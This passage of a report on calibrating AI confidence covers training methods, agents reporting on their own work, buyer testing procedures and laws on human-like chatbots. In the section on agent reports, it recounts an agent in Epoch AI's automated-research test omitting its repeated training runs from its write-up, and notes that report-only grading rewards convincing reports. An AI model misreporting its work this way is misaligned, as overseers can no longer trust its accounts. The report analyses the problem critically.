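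The formula encourages low confidence in poor replies, but unlike the MIT reward, it gives the model no reason to state an intermediate probability such as 0.7. The adjustment is linear in s, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. The formula also treats the reward model's score as the truth, so it would still reward high confidence in a persuasive error.

Strengthening the adjustment improved calibration further but slightly lowered the model's score on a test of conversation, from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10.

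The paper's evidence that RLHF causes overconfidence is less consistent than its evidence about reward models. After RLHF, the models gave the highest confidence ratings to more of their answers. But when the Llama model answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of the six question sets because its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

### Why calibration isn't enough

A model that says "70%" for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence makes that distinction. A user with time to check only 50 of 100 answers might want to start with the least confident, but this model's scores wouldn't help them choose because they are all the same.

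| 100 answers, 70 right | Calibration gap | AUROC | Errors found, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 15 |
| Says 90% for 50 (45 right) and 50% for 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Says 99% for the first 50 and 95% for the others | 27 points | 0.74 | 25 |

The third system is badly overconfident, but it is as useful for finding errors as the second. A user with enough past cases could also correct for the overconfidence by reading its "99%" as 90% and its "95%" as 50%. Relabelling can't help with the first system, because all its answers have the same label.

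Training can improve a model's calibration without improving its discrimination, which is its ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. When the researchers trained one of the models with the MIT reward, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few high confidence values it used often, until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

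Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model outputs. If a model almost never outputs "30%" as its confidence, training rarely reinforces that answer, even when it would have earned a higher reward. After training, one model got 39% fewer answers right on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a step before reinforcement learning. They had the model attempt each question 50 times and gave each attempt a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's result (100% if correct, 0% if incorrect). If 30 of the 50 attempts were correct, those attempts got a target of 80% and the incorrect ones got 30%. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. The model learned reasoning only from the correct attempts but learned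 confidence from all 50.

With this extra step, the MIT method's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on unfamiliar subjects. The step also improved four other training methods. On unfamiliar subjects, though, the model still gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one more than a quarter of the time.

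Another approach, proposed in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), is to train a direct readout of the model's confidence instead of having the model write out a number. A product could show the result as a label, but the model's own sentences might still sound more confident than the label indicates.

### Turning probabilities into words

Training a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't necessarily teach it when to use words like "probably". OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user asks for them, so the words they use to express confidence also need to match their accuracy.

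Telling a model to hedge when it is unsure sometimes helps. Tao and colleagues tested this instruction by converting the wording of models' answers into confidence scores. On hard factual questions, it reduced GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.34 and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely improved, and its calibration error was still 0.63 with the instruction. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on well-hedged answers, which improved both measures.

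*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model to use hedges that match its internal confidence. The hedges come from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Some versions put the hedge within the sentence and others add it at the end. To test the result, the researchers split each response into claims and check how far the model's other responses agree with them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that the method improved the calibration of hedges. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass the agreement test by stating the mistake confidently, since its wording would match its internal confidence.

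Other systems edit the hedges after the model has written its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a dictionary of hedges, each scored for how confident it sounds. Three small language models supplied the scores, so they may not reliably reflect how people read the phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a finding that models interpret such words much as people do, but that their beliefs about the statement distort the interpretation.

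People also disagree about what probability words mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects figures from several studies of human readers. In a 1967 study, readers took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In a 1982 study, about a quarter of readers took it to mean less than 55%, and about another quarter took it to mean more than 85%. So no training method can give a model a single word that all readers will take to mean 70%.

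Tao and colleagues also collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences. Their software for scoring hedges was typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But they discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, which left only 12,762. The software therefore predicts a typical reader's rating well, but the test understates how much readers differ.

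A short list of words also carries less information than numbers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the MIT reward to say "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when it gave percentages. A longer list could recover some of the lost information, as long as readers can tell the phrases apart.

### Agents that report on their own work

The training experiments above scored models on separate questions, each with one checkable answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps and then write a report with dozens of claims, and a small error in confidence at each step can become a large one by the end. Suppose an agent is 98% sure of each of 20 steps but is really right 96% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, it would put its chance of success at

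0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

when the true figure is

0.96²⁰ ≈ 44%

A calibration test would need many hundreds of cases to detect a 2-point gap between confidence and accuracy on single steps, but it could detect a 23-point gap on completed tasks with about 40 cases.

Lee and Lee's method is a small step towards calibrating agents. A model trained this way states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. If the answer is right, the model loses reward when the two differ. If the answer is wrong, it loses more reward the higher its stated confidence in its reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, this lowered the calibration error to between 0.16 and 0.19 for the three models tested. However, nobody checked the reasoning during training, so a model could be rewarded for stating high confidence in faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

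Each claim in a report needs its own confidence level. Tan and colleagues describe a method that gives every sentence a confidence score and rewards the model according to whether the sentence is true. An agent's claims about the outside world could be scored this way, as long as someone has the resources to check them.

An agent's claims about its own work need a different check. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, one agent left its repeated training runs out of its write-up. Every sentence in such a report could be true and well calibrated, so scoring each sentence would miss the omission. If the grader sees only the report, training also rewards the agent for writing a convincing one. The grader needs to either repeat the work independently or check the logs to see how many runs there were and which results the agent left out.

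Some overconfidence can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers. The total shouldn't exceed 100%, but on unfamiliar questions it often did, even after calibration training. A security team could run a similar check by having an agent investigate the same incident three times. If it names three mutually exclusive causes with 80%, 70% and 60% confidence, the total is 210%, and at least two of the reports are wrong. If all three runs name the same cause, they may still all be wrong.

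### How a buyer can test calibration

A hospital, law firm or security team can't retrain a commercial model, but it can measure the model's calibration on its own cases. This is worth doing even if the developer publishes good figures, since calibration on familiar questions carries over only partly to new ones. The test has five steps:

1. Choose past cases with known outcomes, in the same mixture as everyday work. Remove anything from the files that gives away the outcome.
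2. Have the system answer each case and state its confidence, with the settings and instructions that staff will use.
3. Record the confidence before anyone looks up the outcome, and have someone who hasn't seen the system's answer decide what the right one was.
4. Group the answers by stated confidence.
5. Compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers.

If the system expresses confidence in words, the buyer can group its answers by phrase, with a separate group for plain statements. The buyer then learns how often answers marked "probably" are right in its own work, without having to decide what the word means. Alternatively, the buyer can tell the system to pick from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). That scale puts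 "Likely" at 60% to 70%, a little below what readers in the 1967 study took it to mean, so staff should see the numbers too.

Here is an invented result for 400 cases:

| Average stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 77% to 87% |
| 80% | 100 | 73 | 73% | 64% to 82% |
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 42% to 62% |

The last column allows for chance. For a share a among n cases, the margin is about

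1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

This system is clearly overconfident when its stated confidence is 95%, because 95% is well outside the range. The other two groups are compatible with good calibration. Overall, 72% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 81%. Tan and colleagues measure bias as accuracy minus average confidence, which here is −9 points. The system's confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since its highest-confidence answers were right most often. Staff could keep using it and read "95%" as roughly 82%, then confirm that figure on new cases.

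The number of cases the buyer needs depends on the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy that matters. The next table shows how many cases give an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence in answers given at 90% confidence.

| True share right when the system says 90% | Answers needed at that level |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 25 |
| 80% | About 85 |
| 85% | About 320 |
| 88% | About 1,900 |

A few hundred cases are therefore enough to find serious overconfidence but not to confirm fine distinctions. Claims of very high confidence take more cases to check. If a system assigns 99% confidence to its answers and makes no mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 cases without a mistake.

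These numbers apply to each level of confidence, not to the whole test. If only 5% of a system's answers have a confidence below 50%, the buyer needs about 2,000 cases to get 100 such answers. The buyer can save effort by running the system on many cases, then looking up the outcomes for all the low-confidence answers and only a sample of the others. Any overall average then has to weight each group by how common it is in everyday work.

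An expected calibration error from a small test can also mislead buyers, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten confidence levels, even a perfectly calibrated system will show an error of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, the error is about 0.03. For a small test, sorting the answers into three or four larger groups is more informative than using ten tiny ones.

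The results apply only to the version tested. Developers update models and change their tone every few months, so a buyer should keep the test cases private and rerun them after each update.

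## What does the law require of AI that sounds confident or human?

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how human an AI may seem but have said very little about how confident it may sound. China, the EU and California now require certain chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. None of these rules requires developers to measure calibration or specifies when a system should hedge. The closest provision, in the EU AI Act, concerns the people who oversee an AI rather than the wording of its answers, and it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

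### Four rules on human-like AI

Three of the four rules in the table are in force. The fourth, the EU KIDS Act, is a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states can still change or reject.

| | Status | Covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Private lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
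| China's interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and an order to stop the service |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | AI companions and general chatbots open to minors | Up to 6% of global revenue, but possibly not for chatbots |

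China's rules go the furthest of the four. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. They must repeat this prominently if a user shows signs of excessive dependence, and remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative, or keep talking to a user who wants to leave. Article 8 also forbids pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, which is the closest any of the four rules comes to banning sycophancy.

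The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. These include many of the uses in which people rely on AI for facts. The Measures therefore don't cover a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong drug dose, unless it also engages the user in continuing emotional interaction.

The fines are small for a large company, but the Measures have already changed products. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI services Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended features such as customised romantic companions and recreations of dead people.

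Article 50 of the EU AI Act is much broader but requires less. Providers must design a system so that people know they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. NYSBA's *The Impact of the EU AI Act* explains that the duty applies to companies anywhere in the world if people in the EU use the system or its output. Article 50 doesn't limit what the system does next, so a chatbot could say it is an AI, then tell the user it had missed them all day, and still comply. The Act separately bans some manipulative and exploitative practices. According to 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, the official guidelines on those bans describe chatbots that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children.

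California's SB 243 requires operators to notify users that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Rogers (2026) describes it more broadly than the statute does, as covering any conversational AI service.

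The Chinese and Californian reminders are both triggered by continuous use, so someone who talks to an AI companion for 90 minutes every evening would see neither.

As Roeingh (2026) describes it in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

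LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, gives a maximum penalty of 6% of global annual revenue. This matches the maximum under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the authorities responsible for the Digital Services Act would supervise social media, while those responsible for the AI Act would supervise chatbots. A different limit may therefore apply to chatbots.

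Children under 13 could use chatbots only through parental controls, which relies on parents knowing what their children use. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%.

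### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it.

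An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties. Under the earlier timetable, described in a Council of the EU document, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

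Even then, Article 14 won't apply to many of the cases in which overconfident output has caused trouble. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a court research the law, but not AI that helps a barrister write a brief. It also includes AI that triages emergency patients, but usually wouldn't include AI that triages security alerts.

Awareness is also a weak safeguard. Wrong recommendations still misled the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial, while information about the AI's accuracy helped those in the follow-up trial. A provider could meet the "remain aware" wording with a paragraph of training material, although the duty to help overseers interpret the output might justify asking for more.

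Articles 13 and 15 of the Act come closer to regulating confidence, since they require providers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But a system whose instructions correctly state that it is 90% accurate can still word its wrong answers exactly like its right ones, and the person reading those answers may never have seen the instructions.

### Accuracy claims in advertisements and in answers

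Consumer law already limits how confident a company may sound about its product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and a company needs evidence for any factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, partly because its developers had trained it on academic writing. The FTC's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

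In the terms used for AI models, Workado's advertising was overconfident by 45 percentage points. The FTC's case concerned the company's claim about its product as a whole, while a chatbot that says "I'm 100% certain" makes a claim about one answer. A company could advertise the chatbot's average accuracy honestly even if the chatbot sounded far too sure of its wrong answers.

A company can be liable when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The passenger won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and he had reasonably relied on its wrong answer. A hedge might have made that reliance less reasonable, so liability gives companies some reason to add warnings, whether to the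 doubtful answers or as a general disclaimer under every answer. The general disclaimer is easier because the company doesn't have to work out which answers are doubtful.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), would forbid providers from knowingly programming a chatbot to make statements that would lead a reasonable person to think it was designed to provide psychological care that requires a licence. The FTC would enforce it. A chatbot that made no such claim could still give bad advice in a confident tone.

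Regulators can also penalise companion apps under existing laws that don't regulate style. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, far more than the maximum under China's Measures. The fine was for inadequate age checks and the handling of personal data, not the app's affectionate manner. Three organisations have complained to the FTC about Replika's marketing, but a complaint isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

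### Do disclosures change what people do?

Telling people they are dealing with an AI can have a large effect if they would otherwise have assumed it was a person. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from people or from a voice bot. The bot sold as well as skilled staff when it did not disclose what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it identified itself as a bot at the start of the call. Customers thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

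Labels had much less effect in an experiment on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the messages were, even though most people believed the labels.

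The two results are compatible, since people may hang up on a machine selling them a loan and still judge a written argument by its content. Neither experiment measured whether people accepted wrong answers to factual questions. In most of the experiments on reliance, however, participants knew that the advice came from an AI and still accepted many of its errors, so an Article 50 notice would have given them no new information. Such a notice protects people from being deceived about who is talking, which is worthwhile in itself, but it shouldn't be expected to reduce overreliance on a chatbot that everyone already knows is an AI.

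Standing disclaimers such as "this may be wrong" also seem to have little effect. The reminders in Bo and colleagues' study made only a small difference, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment a button for checking the answer worked better than a warning icon. When the same disclaimer appears under every answer, users can't tell from it which ones to check. A law meant to change how much users rely on AI would do better to require an easy way to check answers, or warnings tied to particular answers, than another standing disclaimer.

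### Objections to regulating style

Vague terms are the most serious problem. Roeingh gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over several months the child may come to depend on the companion. The provider would have to predict this before release, and "dependency" has no agreed threshold.

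A trial could in principle show whether a feature causes dependence, but it would have to be large. If 5% of young users became dependent on a plain chatbot and 7% on one with a memory, a provider would need about 2,200 minors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would also have to follow them for months and deliberately expose half of them to the suspected harm.

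Chinese lawyers have raised similar concerns. Geopolitechs argued in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* that the December 2025 draft would be very hard to turn into compliance steps. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final Measures still need better definitions, and suggest a general description backed by a list of examples.

Broad definitions can also cover the wrong products. The CHAT Act, a US bill on companion chatbots, covers systems whose main purpose is to simulate interpersonal interaction. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* warns that this definition could extend to general-purpose AI, and *Leveling Up Regulation*, by Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski, warns that it could include video game characters.

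One solution is to list forbidden behaviour instead of forbidden effects. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* restricts claiming to have feelings or desires, simulating a personal relationship, and prompting the user to come back for companionship. A regulator could look for all three in chat transcripts. But the list might also cover "I'm sorry to hear that", which few people would want to ban. A chatbot that avoided all three could also still encourage dependence by being endlessly patient and agreeable.

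Compliance could also put users' privacy at risk and be expensive for small companies. To treat minors differently, a provider has to know which users are minors. LaCasse quotes an industry lobbyist who says that collecting identity data on this scale would create a target for cybercriminals, and a consumer advocate who also worries about privacy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues against age checks for all users and for a system that flags children's accounts. Small companies would find safety assessments hardest to afford, but the KIDS Act exempts them only from monitoring after release.

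In the United States, limits on what a chatbot may say also raise a free-speech question that the courts haven't settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared to treat the output of Character.AI, a companion service, as protected speech at that stage. The parties later settled. US courts generally allow governments to make businesses disclose plain facts, so a rule requiring a chatbot to say "this is an AI" should be fairly easy to defend. A ban on saying "I missed you" would be harder to defend, because it restricts the content of what the chatbot says.

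Strict rules could also remove benefits that people value. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health, alongside suicides allegedly linked to such systems. 杨 describes a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who likes that her AI assistant never gets impatient when she repeats a question. The same article mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 users in which companions eased loneliness, but long-term use was linked to more anxiety and depression. In the French survey, half of the teenagers who regularly used companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers. Galissaire points out that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. Most trials of human-like style were too short to settle whether companions cause dependence,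 so lawmakers are weighing harms and benefits that are both uncertain.

The KIDS Act restricts chatbot memory because it makes a companion feel like someone who knows the user. But a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight may miss the warning signs the next day. The proposal includes a safety exception that addresses this, but to apply it, a provider must decide in advance which memories matter for safety.

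A rule on confidence would avoid some of these difficulties, because calibration can be defined and tested. Regulators could require developers to publish how often their systems' answers are right when marked "probably", marked "definitely", or unmarked. Such a rule wouldn't dictate any wording, so it would resemble a factual disclosure more than a limit on speech. The results would depend on the questions, so regulators would need to choose them or check that they resembled real use. Otherwise a developer could pick easy questions and report good calibration for a system that is badly overconfident on a hospital's hardest cases.
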